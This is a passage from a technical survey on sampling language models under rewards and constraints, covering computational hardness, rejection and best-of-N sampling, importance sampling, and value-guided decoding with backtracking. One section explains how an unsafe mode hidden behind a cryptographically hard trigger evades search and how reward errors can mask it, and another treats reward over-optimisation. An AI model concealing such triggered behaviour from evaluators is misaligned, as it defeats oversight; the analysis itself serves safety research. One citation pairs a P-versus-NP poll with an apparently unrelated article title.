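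Inverting f can be written as a 3-SAT problem with about one variable for each elementary step in computing f. If f takes a constant number of steps per bit, the preprint's algorithm would invert it in less than exponential time. If f takes m log m steps or more, the algorithm gives no such speedup. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes the same limit for other problems whose encodings need n log n variables.

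Gupta and colleagues point out that the base model's network can be shallow, because there are candidate one-way functions in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Under the preprint's bound, those functions cannot be exponentially hard to invert, but they could still be superpolynomially hard, so the first bound would still apply to shallow networks.

If P equalled NP, every function that is quick to compute would also be quick to invert, and both bounds would lose their basis. Croucher reports in *Pope Francis Saw the ‘Gates of Hell.’* that the question was still open in late November 2026, and cites a 2019 poll in which 88% of respondents expected that P does not equal NP.

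### Fixing how a text ends

A language model can write the same pair as text, with the bits of s followed by the bits of f(s). Every next-token probability is quick to compute. Sampling a text that ends in a given z requires inverting f, even though continuing from a given s is trivial.

Pachet and Roy prove hardness for even simpler conditions, though only in the worst case. Their model writes m random bits and stops if these satisfy a logical formula. Otherwise, it adds one of two symbols, each with probability 1/2. A text whose bits satisfy the formula therefore has probability 2⁻ᵐ, and any other text has half that probability. If the formula has a solution, the most probable text contains one, so finding the most probable text is NP-hard.

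For sampling, the condition is that the text stops at the earlier point. Take the formula "(v₁ or v₂) and (v₁ or v₃)". All four assignments with v₁ = 1 satisfy it, but only one with v₁ = 0 does, so Z = 5/8. The base model opens with 1 half the time, and the tilted distribution opens with 1 80% of the time. Computing that 80% means counting the solutions with v₁ = 1 and those with v₁ = 0, which is #P-hard for formulas in general. A program that only blocks forbidden tokens as they come up would open with 1 half the time and reach a dead end in three runs out of eight.

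The condition here is a fixed length, which a finite-state machine can check. All the difficulty comes from the base model, whereas in Botta and colleagues' knapsack example it comes from the constraint. Pachet and Roy extend the result to metre, such as a line of exactly twelve syllables, by counting each token as one syllable. They also apply it to filling a gap in a text, where it is easy to condition on the words before the gap but not on those after it.

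### Targets with no efficient next-token form

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* proves that, if P ≠ NP, we cannot in general do the hard computation once by training a new model that generates only allowed texts. In the proof, the base model writes a logical formula followed by a proposed assignment, and the constraint allows only texts in which the assignment satisfies the formula. If a fast next-token model produced exactly the allowed texts, anyone could feed it a formula and multiply the next-token probabilities to get the probability that a text begins with that formula. This probability is positive exactly when the formula has a solution, so the model could be used to solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

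The proof depends on the difference between zero and a very small number. It does not apply to a model that gives unsolvable formulas a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, though such a model would be good enough for any practical purpose.

One-way functions give a hardness result that also covers approximate models. Suppose the base model outputs 2n uniformly random bits, split into a string y followed by a string x, and the reward allows only texts with y = f(x), where f is a one-way function. The tilted distribution is then a random x preceded by f(x). An ordinary program can sample from it by choosing x first and computing f(x). A next-token model has to write y first and then find an x with f(x) = y, which is hard because f is one-way.

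*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the KL divergence from this tilted distribution to the output of any polynomial-size next-token sampler is more than log n nats, provided the sampler keeps no hidden memory between tokens. The proof gives the sampler an image of the one-way function as its opening tokens and lets it generate the rest. If the KL divergence is K, the rest is a correct preimage with probability at least e^(−K). If K were at most log n, the sampler would find a preimage with probability at least 1/n, which is too high for a one-way function.

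The gap is much larger for another distribution. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that if one-way functions exist, then for some easily sampled distributions every efficient next-token model has an excess loss proportional to the length of the text. In the paper's example, a program expands a short random seed into a long string, and the text is that string followed by the seed. No efficient predictor can tell the string from coin tosses, so its loss is nearly a full bit per symbol, although only the seed is random.

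These two results concern the order in which a model writes its output, and a different kind of generator can avoid them. Arnon and colleagues show that a model able to insert tokens anywhere can write x first and then insert f(x) before it. A model with enough hidden memory could also choose x before writing anything. Neither change helps with the original problem of finding s from f(s), which is hard for every fast algorithm.

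### Exact conditioning with bounded memory

If a model's next token depends only on a short stretch of recent text, the sum over completions can be computed with a small table. Consider a Markov model with tokens a and b, in which each token depends only on the one before. The first token is a or b with equal probability. The next token is b 10% of the time after a and 50% of the time after b. The condition is that a three-token text ends in b.

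| Tokens still to write | Chance of ending in b if the last token was a | Chance if it was b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

We compute each row from the one above it. For example, if the last token was *a* and two tokens are left, the chance is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.14. These entries are the value function, and they give Z = (0.14 + 0.30)/2 = 0.22. Under the tilted distribution, 0.30/0.44, or 68%, of texts start with *b*. A text of 1,000 tokens needs only about 2,000 entries, although there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

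Checking some conditions, such as "b appears an even number of times", requires information beyond the last token. A finite-state machine can track that information, and the table then has one entry for each combination of last token and machine state. *Attractive and Repulsive Pattern Control in Sequence Generation* (2026) credits this construction to Papadopoulos, Pachet, Roy and Sakellariou.

A related method handles Markov models whose memory varies in length by keeping only the contexts the model retained from its training data. *Exact Regular-Constrained Variable-Order Markov Generation via Sparse Context-State Belief Propagation* (2026) checks the method on examples small enough to list every sequence, and the computed probabilities match the exact ones up to rounding error.

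Even when a model has bounded memory, sampling from it can be hard under a condition that links distant positions. *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints* (2017) shows that exact sampling becomes #P-complete when chosen pairs of positions must hold the same token. A dynamic programming table would have to record the first token of every pair whose second position has not yet been reached.

Modern language models have a finite context window, so in principle the table exists for them too, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of only 1,000 tokens, it would need about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rows.

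### Do ordinary conditions behave like this?

Chatbot users don't ask for the inverse of a one-way function, so this hardness result may not apply to ordinary requests. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their distribution is not very "nice" and that people run approximate conditional samplers every day with decent results. Their theorem holds for typical measurements of the distribution they built and does not establish hardness for typical photographs.

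Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, call the hard distribution "adversarial" and "bizarre", and show that a rough estimate of the answer can remove the difficulty. In a simplified version of the construction, a guess within distance 1/3 of the true output identifies s, which leaves only one Gaussian to sample from. Their general algorithm runs in polynomial time if it starts from a good enough estimate and the base density has roughly a single peak in the surrounding region. Medical imaging may be such a case, since older methods already give a fair reconstruction to start from.

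*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) also finds that sampling correctly within a small neighbourhood is feasible. Giving different neighbourhoods their correct shares of the probability is the hard part, and these shares determine the mass of a rare mode.

For everyday conditions on text, there is neither a proof of hardness nor a general exact method. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* uses the example of avoiding the word "malaria". Exact conditioning would lower the probability of an opening about mosquitoes raising the risk of something, because that opening often leads to "malaria". Blocking the word only when it comes up leaves the opening's probability unchanged. According to the paper, there is no known exact next-token form for such a filter on a neural model, but the paper does not prove that none exists. Rejection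 sampling is exact here and needs few attempts, because most texts don't mention malaria.

Cryptographic cases occur in ordinary text, since a web page may list two large primes and then their product. Conditioning a realistic model on a page ending in a given product is hard because it requires factoring that product. But such pages are a tiny part of what a model writes, and they don't make it hard to condition on a polite answer.

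### Unsafe modes behind a hard-to-find trigger

If a prompt and its answer are treated as one text, supplying the prompt is conditioning on the opening, which is trivial. Searching for prompts that lead to a harmful answer is conditioning on the ending, which can be as hard as inverting a one-way function. So a model could have an unsafe mode that appears only after a particular prompt. Anyone with that prompt could reach the mode in one draw, but no fast search would find it.

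So if one-way functions exist, no fast, general search can be guaranteed to find every such mode, and a failure by such a search to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Exact next-token probabilities or access to the weights would not change this, because the obstacle is computation, not missing information. Someone studying the weights might still notice that a mechanism exists without being able to find its trigger.

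The theorems are not evidence that ordinary training produces modes like this. A trigger left by accident in training may resemble other prompts that cause milder versions of the same behaviour, and a search can use those prompts to find it. The cryptographic constructions work because a wrong guess gives no useful information about the trigger. Users are also very unlikely to discover the trigger by accident if it is effectively a random 100-bit string, so the main danger would come from someone who already knows it.

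Hardness can also hide an error in the reward. Suppose β = 1 and the unsafe mode has a base mass of 2⁻⁶⁰. The reward model mistakenly scores this mode at 50, while everything else scores 0. The mode then holds more than 99.9% of the tilted mass, but a sampler that cannot find the trigger will almost never return an output from it. The developer sees harmless outputs and has no sign that the target distribution is almost entirely harmful.

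Blocking the harmful answer can be much easier than finding the prompt that triggers it. A filter that detects the answer can block it whatever the prompt was. When prompts and answers are sampled together from the base model, almost all draws are harmless, so conditioning on harm rejects almost all of them, while conditioning on harmlessness rejects very few.

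## How many draws best-of-N and rejection sampling need

A filter that redraws until the answer is harmless is a simple form of rejection sampling. Rejection sampling, importance sampling and best-of-N all treat the base model as a black box. They draw complete outputs from p and then compute the rewards, without steering generation. This makes them easy to run on any model, but they can only return outputs the base model has produced, so reaching a rare mode takes many draws.

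### Rejection sampling

To sample from a general tilt, rejection sampling draws x from p and accepts it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward any output can get, and repeats until it accepts one. Accepted outputs follow q exactly, because p(x) times the acceptance probability is proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)/β). The average number of draws per accepted output is exp(r_max/β)/Z, which equals the coverage, the largest value of q(x)/p(x).

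In the three-mode example from the first section, that is about 5,700 draws. The sampler accepts every C text, but only about one B text in 3,000 and one A text in 22,000.

Rejection sampling needs the maximum reward, r_max, in advance. With β = 1, overestimating r_max by 3 makes the sampler 20 times slower, but its outputs still follow the tilted distribution exactly. If the estimate is too low, the sampler runs faster but samples from the wrong distribution. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 texts, finds no C among them, which has a 90% chance of happening, and takes B's reward of 2 as the maximum. The sampler then needs only 4.5 draws per output, but it returns C about 0.05% of the time instead of 57%.

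Accepting an approximate sample reduces the number of draws only a little here. A method that picks one of N base draws can return C only if C is among them, which has probability at most N/10,000. To come within total variation distance 0.1 of q, it must return C at least 47% of the time, so it needs at least 4,700 draws. Block and Polyanskiy proved a general version of this bound in 2023, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) applies it to language models. The general bound uses the amount by which q(x)/p(x) exceeds a threshold M, counted as zero where it doesn't and averaged over p. Coming within total variation distance ε of q requires at least as many draws as the smallest M for which this average is at most ε.

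### Best-of-N and importance sampling

Best-of-N draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest reward. Self-normalised importance sampling also draws N outputs, but weights each by exp(r(x)/β) and divides the weights by their sum. The weighted average of any quantity then estimates its average under q. Picking one draw at random, with these weights as probabilities, gives a single output. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) calls this soft best-of-N and treats it as a link between best-of-N and the tilted distribution.

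The table applies both methods to the three-mode example:

| Draws N | Best-of-N returns A | Best-of-N returns B | Best-of-N returns C | Soft best-of-N returns C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 8,500 | almost never | 43% | 57% | 39% |
| 100,000 | almost never | 0.005% | 99.995% | 56% |
| Tilted distribution q | 23% | 19% | 57% | 57% |

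Soft best-of-N approaches q as N grows. Best-of-N misses C at small N, gives it the right probability near N = 8,500, and gives it too much at larger N. Even at 8,500 it samples q poorly, because it no longer returns A, which should make up 23% of outputs.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. If C's reward were 2.1 instead of 10, C's probability under q would be about 0.05%, but best-of-8,500 would still return C 57% of the time.

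But best-of-N can't make any output more than N times as likely as it was under p, which limits the damage from an unsafe mode whatever scores the reward model gives. For example, if a mode has probability one in ten million under p, best-of-100 returns it with probability at most one in 100,000. An exact sampler of q has no such limit. If the reward model correctly ranks an unsafe mode last, best-of-N returns it only when all N draws fall inside it, so best-of-2 would cut the probability of mode C from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million.

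### The exp(KL) rule

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that, under a condition, about exp(KL(q, p)) draws are both necessary and sufficient. Write L for KL(q, p). Suppose we use exp(L + t) draws to estimate the average of a function f under q, weighting each draw by q(x)/p(x). The expected error is then at most

‖f‖ · [ e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log(q/p) > L + t/2) ],

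where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under q, and P is also a probability under q. In the other direction, the weights q(x)/p(x) should average 1. With only exp(L − t) draws, the chance that they average at least 1 − δ is no more than

e^(−t/2) + P(log(q/p) ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

A companion theorem gives a similar threshold for the self-normalised method, which doesn't need Z.

If log(q/p) is close to its average L for nearly all outputs of the tilted model q, these outputs are about e^L times as likely under q as under the base model p. Together they have nearly all of q's probability, so they have about e^(−L) of p's, and it takes about e^L draws from p to find one.

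The rule is useful, for example, when each text is 100 fair coin tosses, the reward is 0.85 per head, and β = 1. Under q, each toss comes up heads 70% of the time. Chatterjee and Diaconis use this pair of distributions to test their theory. L is 8.2 nats, which suggests about 3,700 draws. The log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, so the threshold is spread over a factor of about 50 in either direction, but for longer texts this spread shrinks relative to L. Exact rejection sampling would need far more draws, because the number it needs is set by the coverage, which is 1.4¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁴. The coverage is this large because of the all-heads text, which has by far the largest ratio but which q almost never produces.

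The three-mode example violates the condition because log(q/p) is −1.3 for A, 0.7 for B and 8.7 for C, all far from the average, L, of about 4.8 nats. This value of L corresponds to 120 draws, but a sample of that size contains no C 98.8% of the time, and the self-normalised estimate of C's mass is then zero. If one C text appears, it receives 99% of the total weight. The theorem's upper bound becomes useful only when L + t/2 reaches 8.7, at about 280,000 draws, where it limits the expected error to 0.14‖f‖.

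Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for estimating the probability of a rare event to within a small relative error. The theorem replaces q with q restricted to the event. All C texts have the same reward, so q restricted to C equals p restricted to C, and its KL divergence from p is log(10,000). This gives a threshold of 10,000 draws, the average number needed to get one C text. C's reward doesn't affect this figure. If the reward model scored C at −10, C's tilted mass would be three in a billion, and base draws would still give an estimate of it once the sample held enough C texts.

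It may be impossible to tell from the draws that a mode is missing. A common check is to estimate the variance of the result from the sample and stop when the estimated variance is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, at which this check very probably passes, whether or not the result is accurate. Their bound on that size is extremely large, but the check also fails in practice. In the coin example, the estimated standard deviation stays fairly small while the true error is large.

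They suggest looking instead at the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs. They also give a case where this fails because the sampler almost never draws a single point that holds half of the target's mass. Mode C causes a similar problem. Nine in ten runs of 1,000 draws contain no C, and in those runs the largest weight is only 0.45% of the total, so the sample looks adequate. Repeating the run a few dozen times would probably reveal C, but not a mode with a base mass of one in a billion.

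### Choosing a better distribution to draw from

Importance sampling draws from a distribution called the proposal and then reweights the draws. The proposal doesn't have to be the base model, and a good one can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) study this for rare events in systems driven by random noise in *Beyond exponential tilting*. Direct sampling needs about 1/P draws for an event of probability P. The classical improvement shifts the noise towards the most likely way for the event to happen.

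In Li and colleagues' two-variable test system, reducing the noise strength from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the event's probability from 3.7 × 10⁻²² to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. The number of draws needed with the shifted proposal only roughly triples, because it grows as one over the square root of the noise strength. They also construct a proposal that follows the shape of the event's boundary, for which a bounded number of draws is enough however weak the noise becomes. They point out that with too few draws, importance sampling systematically underestimates the probability, because the samples with the largest weights haven't been drawn yet.

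These gains require a smooth problem with one dominant route to the event, and that route has to be found first. Someone looking for an unknown harmful mode in a language model doesn't know the route. Fitting a proposal to the few examples already found can also make the estimate worse. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives an example in which minimising KL divergence produces a Gaussian proposal with a variance of 0.047. In that example, any proposal variance below 1/2 makes the weights grow so fast in the tail that the estimate has infinite variance.

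### Why exploration doesn't remove the cost

An algorithm could also choose its draws adaptively, using what it has learned so far. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a lower bound for such algorithms. They assume the reward is unknown at the start, and they count reward labels, such as human ratings, separately from draws from a model. Each output has a list of d numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm sees an output's features only after drawing it.

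The bound holds even if the algorithm can draw from tilted models as well as from p. It may pick any weights θ and receive a sample from the base model tilted by the corresponding reward. In the worst case, it still needs on the order of

min(coverage, exp(R_max/β))

draws, where R_max is the range of the reward. The only escape is to label at least an eighth of all possible outputs. The precise theorem sets R_max to 1, has exp(1/(2β)) as the second term, and requires roughly d ≥ 1/β³. Coverage never exceeds exp(R_max/β), so the simpler formula amounts to the coverage. In the three-mode example, the two terms are about 5,700 and 22,000.

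The proof constructs a problem with one hidden high-reward output, x*, that the base model p rarely produces. A tilted model is likely to produce x* only if its weights θ point in almost exactly the same direction as the true weights. When the dimension d is large, nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to that one, so the number of attempts needed to guess θ grows exponentially with d. The alternative is to draw from p until x* appears, which takes a number of draws roughly equal to the coverage.

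Exploration methods need fewer labels because they request them only for informative outputs. There are d unknown weights, so a number of labels polynomial in d can be enough, however rare x* is. But an algorithm has to draw an output before it can request a label for it, and the informative output here is x* itself. The algorithm may therefore have to draw thousands of familiar outputs, and discard them unlabeled, before it draws x*.

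Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws pairs of outputs and requests labels only when the difference between their features points in a direction that earlier labels cover poorly. The number of labels doesn't depend on the coverage, but the number of draws is proportional to it. After learning the reward, the algorithm generates each output by rejection sampling, which again takes about as many draws as the coverage.

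The bound applies only to algorithms that request whole outputs, so it doesn't cover the diffusion sampler for linear rewards. For language models, Foster and colleagues show that, under a further assumption, working token by token can replace the coverage of whole texts with a token-level version.

### More draws with an imperfect reward model

If the reward model is wrong about some rare outputs, drawing more can make the result worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse it for best-of-N. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error over base draws. Huang and colleagues compare the true reward of best-of-N with that of some good reference distribution s. Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short by at most

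R_max · C/N + ε√N,

where C is the average of s(x)/p(x) over draws from s. This is an average-case coverage, which can be far smaller than the largest ratio.

The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good output. The second term grows because best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely as the base model does, so its mean squared reward error can be up to N times as large. Huang and colleagues prove that, for every large enough N, the shortfall actually reaches about ε√N in some cases. With the best N, the guaranteed bound on the shortfall scales as ε^(2/3). The best possible algorithm achieves a shortfall proportional to ε, which is smaller when ε is small.

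If the reward model mistakenly scores mode C at 10 instead of 0, as before, it is wrong about one output in 10,000, and ε is only 0.1. The average true reward of best-of-N starts at 0.2 for N = 1 and peaks at 1.98 for N = 66. It then falls to 0.85 at N = 8,500 and to almost zero at N = 100,000. Meanwhile, the average score from the reward model keeps rising towards 10.

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the exponential tilt with a milder one. It aims at a distribution proportional to

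p(x) · max(0, r(x) − λ),

where a parameter γ sets the strength and λ is chosen so that the average of max(0, r(x) − λ) over p equals γ. The algorithm estimates λ from base draws and then uses rejection sampling. The probability of an output now grows linearly with its reward, so the method needs only about R_max/γ draws, where the exponential tilt can need exp(R_max/β). In the example with γ = 0.1, the target gives B 99.1% and C 0.9%. More draws bring the sampler closer to this target without raising C's share any further. With a well-chosen γ, the shortfall is proportional to ε, which is optimal up to constants.

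In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the benefit of InferenceTimePessimism over best-of-N depended on the reward model. They compared the two methods on grade-school mathematics problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and a budget of 8,192 draws. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because the answers were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal in that case.

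Sriraman and Block judge best-of-N more favourably because they measure success by win rate, the probability that the chosen output beats a base draw in a direct comparison. By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, although too large an N still does harm. To fix this, they return a random output from the top 1/M of the draws and keep M fixed as N grows. With M = 10 in the example, this returns B 99.9% of the time and C 0.1%. Once N is large, no output becomes more than about M times as likely as under p. This also applies to unsafe modes, so the limit on their probability stops rising with N. But a developer still has to choose M, and with M = 10,000 the method would return only C.

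Another option is to stop drawing before accuracy declines. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a race between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both kinds of score follow Gaussian distributions, the means matter most at small N and the standard deviations at large N. When correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones the larger spread, the incorrect maximum catches up near

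N* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, N* is about 260. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a larger variance.

Their stopping rule fits two Gaussians to the scores seen so far, treats the higher one as the correct answers, and stops once N passes the estimated N*. On problems where best-of-N eventually declines, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer draws. It can't detect a rare mode that hasn't appeared yet, because that mode doesn't affect the fitted curves. Stopping early still reduces the chance of drawing one.

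## Token-by-token decoding with an imperfect value function

Best-of-N and rejection sampling use the reward only once a text is complete. Controlled decoding uses an estimate of the value function at every token, which can save an exponential number of draws. But the estimate usually comes from a trained network, and small errors in it can build up over a long text.

### Why guiding each token is cheap

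At each position, controlled decoding multiplies the base model's probability of each possible next token by V̂, the estimated value of the text with that token added. It then rescales the products to sum to one and draws a token. As the first section explained, the finished text is an exact sample from q if V̂ equals the true value function V.

A program can compute every product if the vocabulary is small, and if it is large, can choose each token by rejection sampling from the base model. The number of draws per token then depends on the token-level coverage, which is the largest ratio of q's probability to p's for any next token after any opening. The ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so the token-level coverage can be 2 while the coverage of whole texts of H tokens is 2ᴴ, as Rohatgi and colleagues point out.

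In an example from Botta and colleagues, the base model generates H fair coin tosses, and only the text with all tails is allowed. On average, rejection sampling of whole texts takes H · 2ᴴ calls to the model, while checking each toss as it is generated takes 2H. For 100 coins, that is about 10³² calls compared with 200.

Their guide is a verifier, which is simpler than a value function because it reports only whether a partial text can still become an allowed one. With a perfect verifier, finding an allowed text takes at most one check per vocabulary item at each position, even in the knapsack problem from the first section. Suppose the coins weigh 3, 5 and 8, and the heads must add up to 11. The verifier rejects tails for the first coin, because 5 and 8 can't make 11. It accepts heads, then rejects heads for the second coin, because that leaves 3 to make with a coin of weight 8. The answer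 is heads, tails, heads. But each check is itself a knapsack problem, so the verifier still has to do the hard computation.

A yes-or-no verifier also isn't enough for sampling from q. Suppose every text is allowed except the one with all heads. The verifier accepts everything until the last toss, when it forces tails if the first H − 1 tosses were all heads. The text with H − 1 heads followed by tails therefore comes out twice as often as any other allowed text, although q gives them all the same probability.

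### A 10% error in the value

Networks that predict V make errors, and Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which a small error makes decoding much less accurate. The base model writes H tokens, each *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and the allowed texts are those without *c*. Under q, each token is therefore equally likely to be *a* or *b*. The estimate V̂ is exact after *b* but too high by a factor of 1 + ε after *a*. Controlled decoding then chooses *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 52.4% for ε = 0.1.

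A single token chosen this way is hard to tell from a fair one, but every token is biased in the same direction, so the excess of *a*s grows in proportion to H. The random variation in their number grows only as √H. The total variation distance from q is therefore at least of order ε√H until it nears its maximum of 1. With ε = 0.1, the distance is about 0.19 for 100 tokens, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

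The distortion is much larger for unusual texts. Each *a* multiplies a text's probability, relative to q, by 1.048, and each *b* multiplies it by 0.952. A 1,000-token text with equal numbers of both is generated about a third as often as it should be. The 1,000-token text made only of *a*s is generated exp(46.5) times as often as it should be, which is more than 10²⁰.

That text is still too improbable ever to appear, but controlled decoding can also make larger sets of texts much more likely. Under q, the probability that a text has at least 600 *a*s is about 1.4 in ten billion. Controlled decoding raises it to about 7 in ten million. If these were the harmful texts, a value function that is never wrong by more than 10% would have made them more than 5,000 times as common.

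### A value that arrives one token late

In the second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model tosses H fair coins, written as 0 or 1, and each 1 multiplies a text's weight by e, so each token is 1 with probability 73% under q. The estimate V̂ is the true value of the text without its newest token. It is within a factor of 2 of V, but it gives both candidates for the next token the same value. Controlled decoding therefore samples from the base model, whose KL divergence from q is 0.12 nats per token.

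Delays like this can come from training. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task in which every fourth or fifth token shows whether the tokens just before it contained an odd number of 1s, and the text is allowed only if the answer is always "even". A network quickly learns to check the token that shows the answer. It takes much longer to learn to compute the answer one token earlier, when a different token can still be chosen.

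### Which errors build up

Both examples depend on V̂ being inconsistent. V̂ is consistent if its value for every partial text equals its average value after one more token from the base model. A consistent V̂ is the exact value function for some other reward, and controlled decoding samples exactly from that reward's tilted distribution. If V̂ is also within 10% of V, the probability of any text, whatever its length, is off by at most a factor of 1.21. Rohatgi and colleagues note that V̂ is automatically consistent when it comes from the ratio of a fine-tuned model's probabilities to the base model's. A separately trained value network need not be consistent.

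Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure error by the size of the inconsistency. If V̂ and its one-step average always agree within a factor of 1 + ε, controlled decoding is within total variation distance 2Hε of its target. This bound becomes useless once H reaches 1/(2ε). A bound in *ETS* (2026) likewise adds up the errors of successive guidance steps. *ETS* points out that the error may differ from step to step, so the bound does not necessarily favour guiding only once, as best-of-N does.

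Zhu and Lu also prove a lower bound for every algorithm that can only draw next tokens and query V̂. In the worst case, getting within distance 1/3 of the target takes on the order of (1 + ε)^(2H/3) steps. For ε = 0.1 and 1,000 tokens, that is more than 10²⁷ steps. One-step errors of 10% can compound until V̂ is wrong about the distant future by a factor of up to 1.1ᴴ. In the two examples above, V̂ stays within a constant factor of V however long the text is, and a better algorithm can correct for the errors.

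### VGB, a walk that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, lets the sampler go back. It treats all partial texts as a tree, with the empty text at the root and complete texts at the leaves, and takes a random walk on it:

1. Start from the empty text.
2. With probability 1/2, do nothing in this step.
3. Otherwise, give each possible next token a weight equal to its base probability times the V̂ of the longer text. Give deletion of the last token a weight equal to the V̂ of the current text.
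4. Choose one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight. From a complete text, the only move is deletion.
5. After a fixed number of steps, return the text if it is complete, and otherwise start again.

In the example with the late value, both new tokens still look equally good. But when the walk moves, it deletes the last token 65% of the time if that token is a 0, and only 41% of the time if it is a 1. So the walk can use the late information to remove a token, even though it arrives too late to help choose that token.

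Each link between a partial text and its extension x₁…xₜ has weight p(x₁…xₜ) · V̂(x₁…xₜ). VGB chooses among the links at its current position in proportion to these weights, so in the long run it spends time at each position in proportion to the total weight of that position's links. A complete text x has only one link, and if the program uses the true reward for complete texts, that link has weight p(x) exp(r(x)/β). The long-run distribution among complete texts is therefore exactly q, and errors in V̂ at earlier tokens affect only how long the walk takes to reach it.

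VGB's walk generalises one that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for drawing random solutions to problems such as satisfying a logical formula, given rough counts of the solutions. Earlier methods fixed one variable at a time and never went back, so errors in the counts accumulated. Sinclair and Jerrum's walk is VGB with a uniform base model and every text either allowed or forbidden.

If V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of V for every partial text, VGB comes within total variation distance δ of q after roughly

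H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

steps, ignoring smaller factors. The walk ends at a complete text only about once in H runs, so the total is of order H³. Making it stay longer at complete texts reduces this to H², close to the lower bound mentioned in the first section. For 100 tokens, H² is 10,000, while controlled decoding takes 100 steps.

The dependence on δ matters because rare modes need a very small δ. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 10⁻⁸ makes VGB only about four times slower. Zhu and Lu's bound for Sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial texts in parallel, grows by a factor of a million for the same change.

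Zhu and Lu also correct controlled decoding without deleting individual tokens. Their method generates a complete text and tracks how much the guidance has distorted its probability. It then either accepts the new text or keeps the previous one, with probabilities that cancel the distortion. If the inconsistency of V̂ is at most of order 1/H, the running time again grows as H³ and only logarithmically with the accuracy.

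### What backtracking achieved in experiments

Botta and colleagues tested a simpler form of backtracking. When a trained verifier rejects the current text, their program deletes the last few tokens and rewrites them with the base model's most probable choices. The idea is that unusual openings cause mistakes, and probable tokens lead back to familiar ones. The method is designed to produce correct texts and does not sample from q.

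A small language model trained on balanced brackets of two types, in texts of 32 tokens, completed 33% of texts correctly from openings where it tended to go wrong. With up to four backtracks of six tokens each, it completed 92%. In another experiment, CodeLlama, a language model for programming, was asked to write 800 tests for a simple Python function. Backtracking raised the share of distinct, correct tests from 66.0% to 71.4%, though the 66.0% figure has a standard error of 4.2 points. A perfect verifier reached only 71.9%, so most of the remaining errors probably came from the base model.

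Rohatgi and colleagues used a similar bracket task to compare VGB with other methods. They fixed an opening made of the rarer bracket type and drew 3,000 completions with each method. None of the methods was given the true reward at the end. Block best-of-N, applied here to single tokens, draws several candidates for the next token and keeps the one with the highest V̂.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct texts |
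|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Controlled decoding | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Block best-of-8 | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Block best-of-32 | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Always keeping the best candidate gives high accuracy but loses nearly all the variety. With 32 candidates, only one correct text remains. The momentum variant makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which eliminates most of the steps.

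In a second test, Rohatgi and colleagues gave the methods the true reward at the end and compared where the opening brackets fell with where they fall under q. VGB was closer than controlled decoding for all 12 openings they tried, with an average error of 0.25 against 0.39. The momentum variant was about as far off as controlled decoding. VGB's remaining error may come partly from the program stopping at the first complete text it reaches, a shortcut that can bias the result.

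The gains on ordinary language models were smaller. When Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general-purpose model, wrote Python tests, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test lengths from 92 to 70. It made no clear difference to the types of object in the tests or the number of distinct tests.

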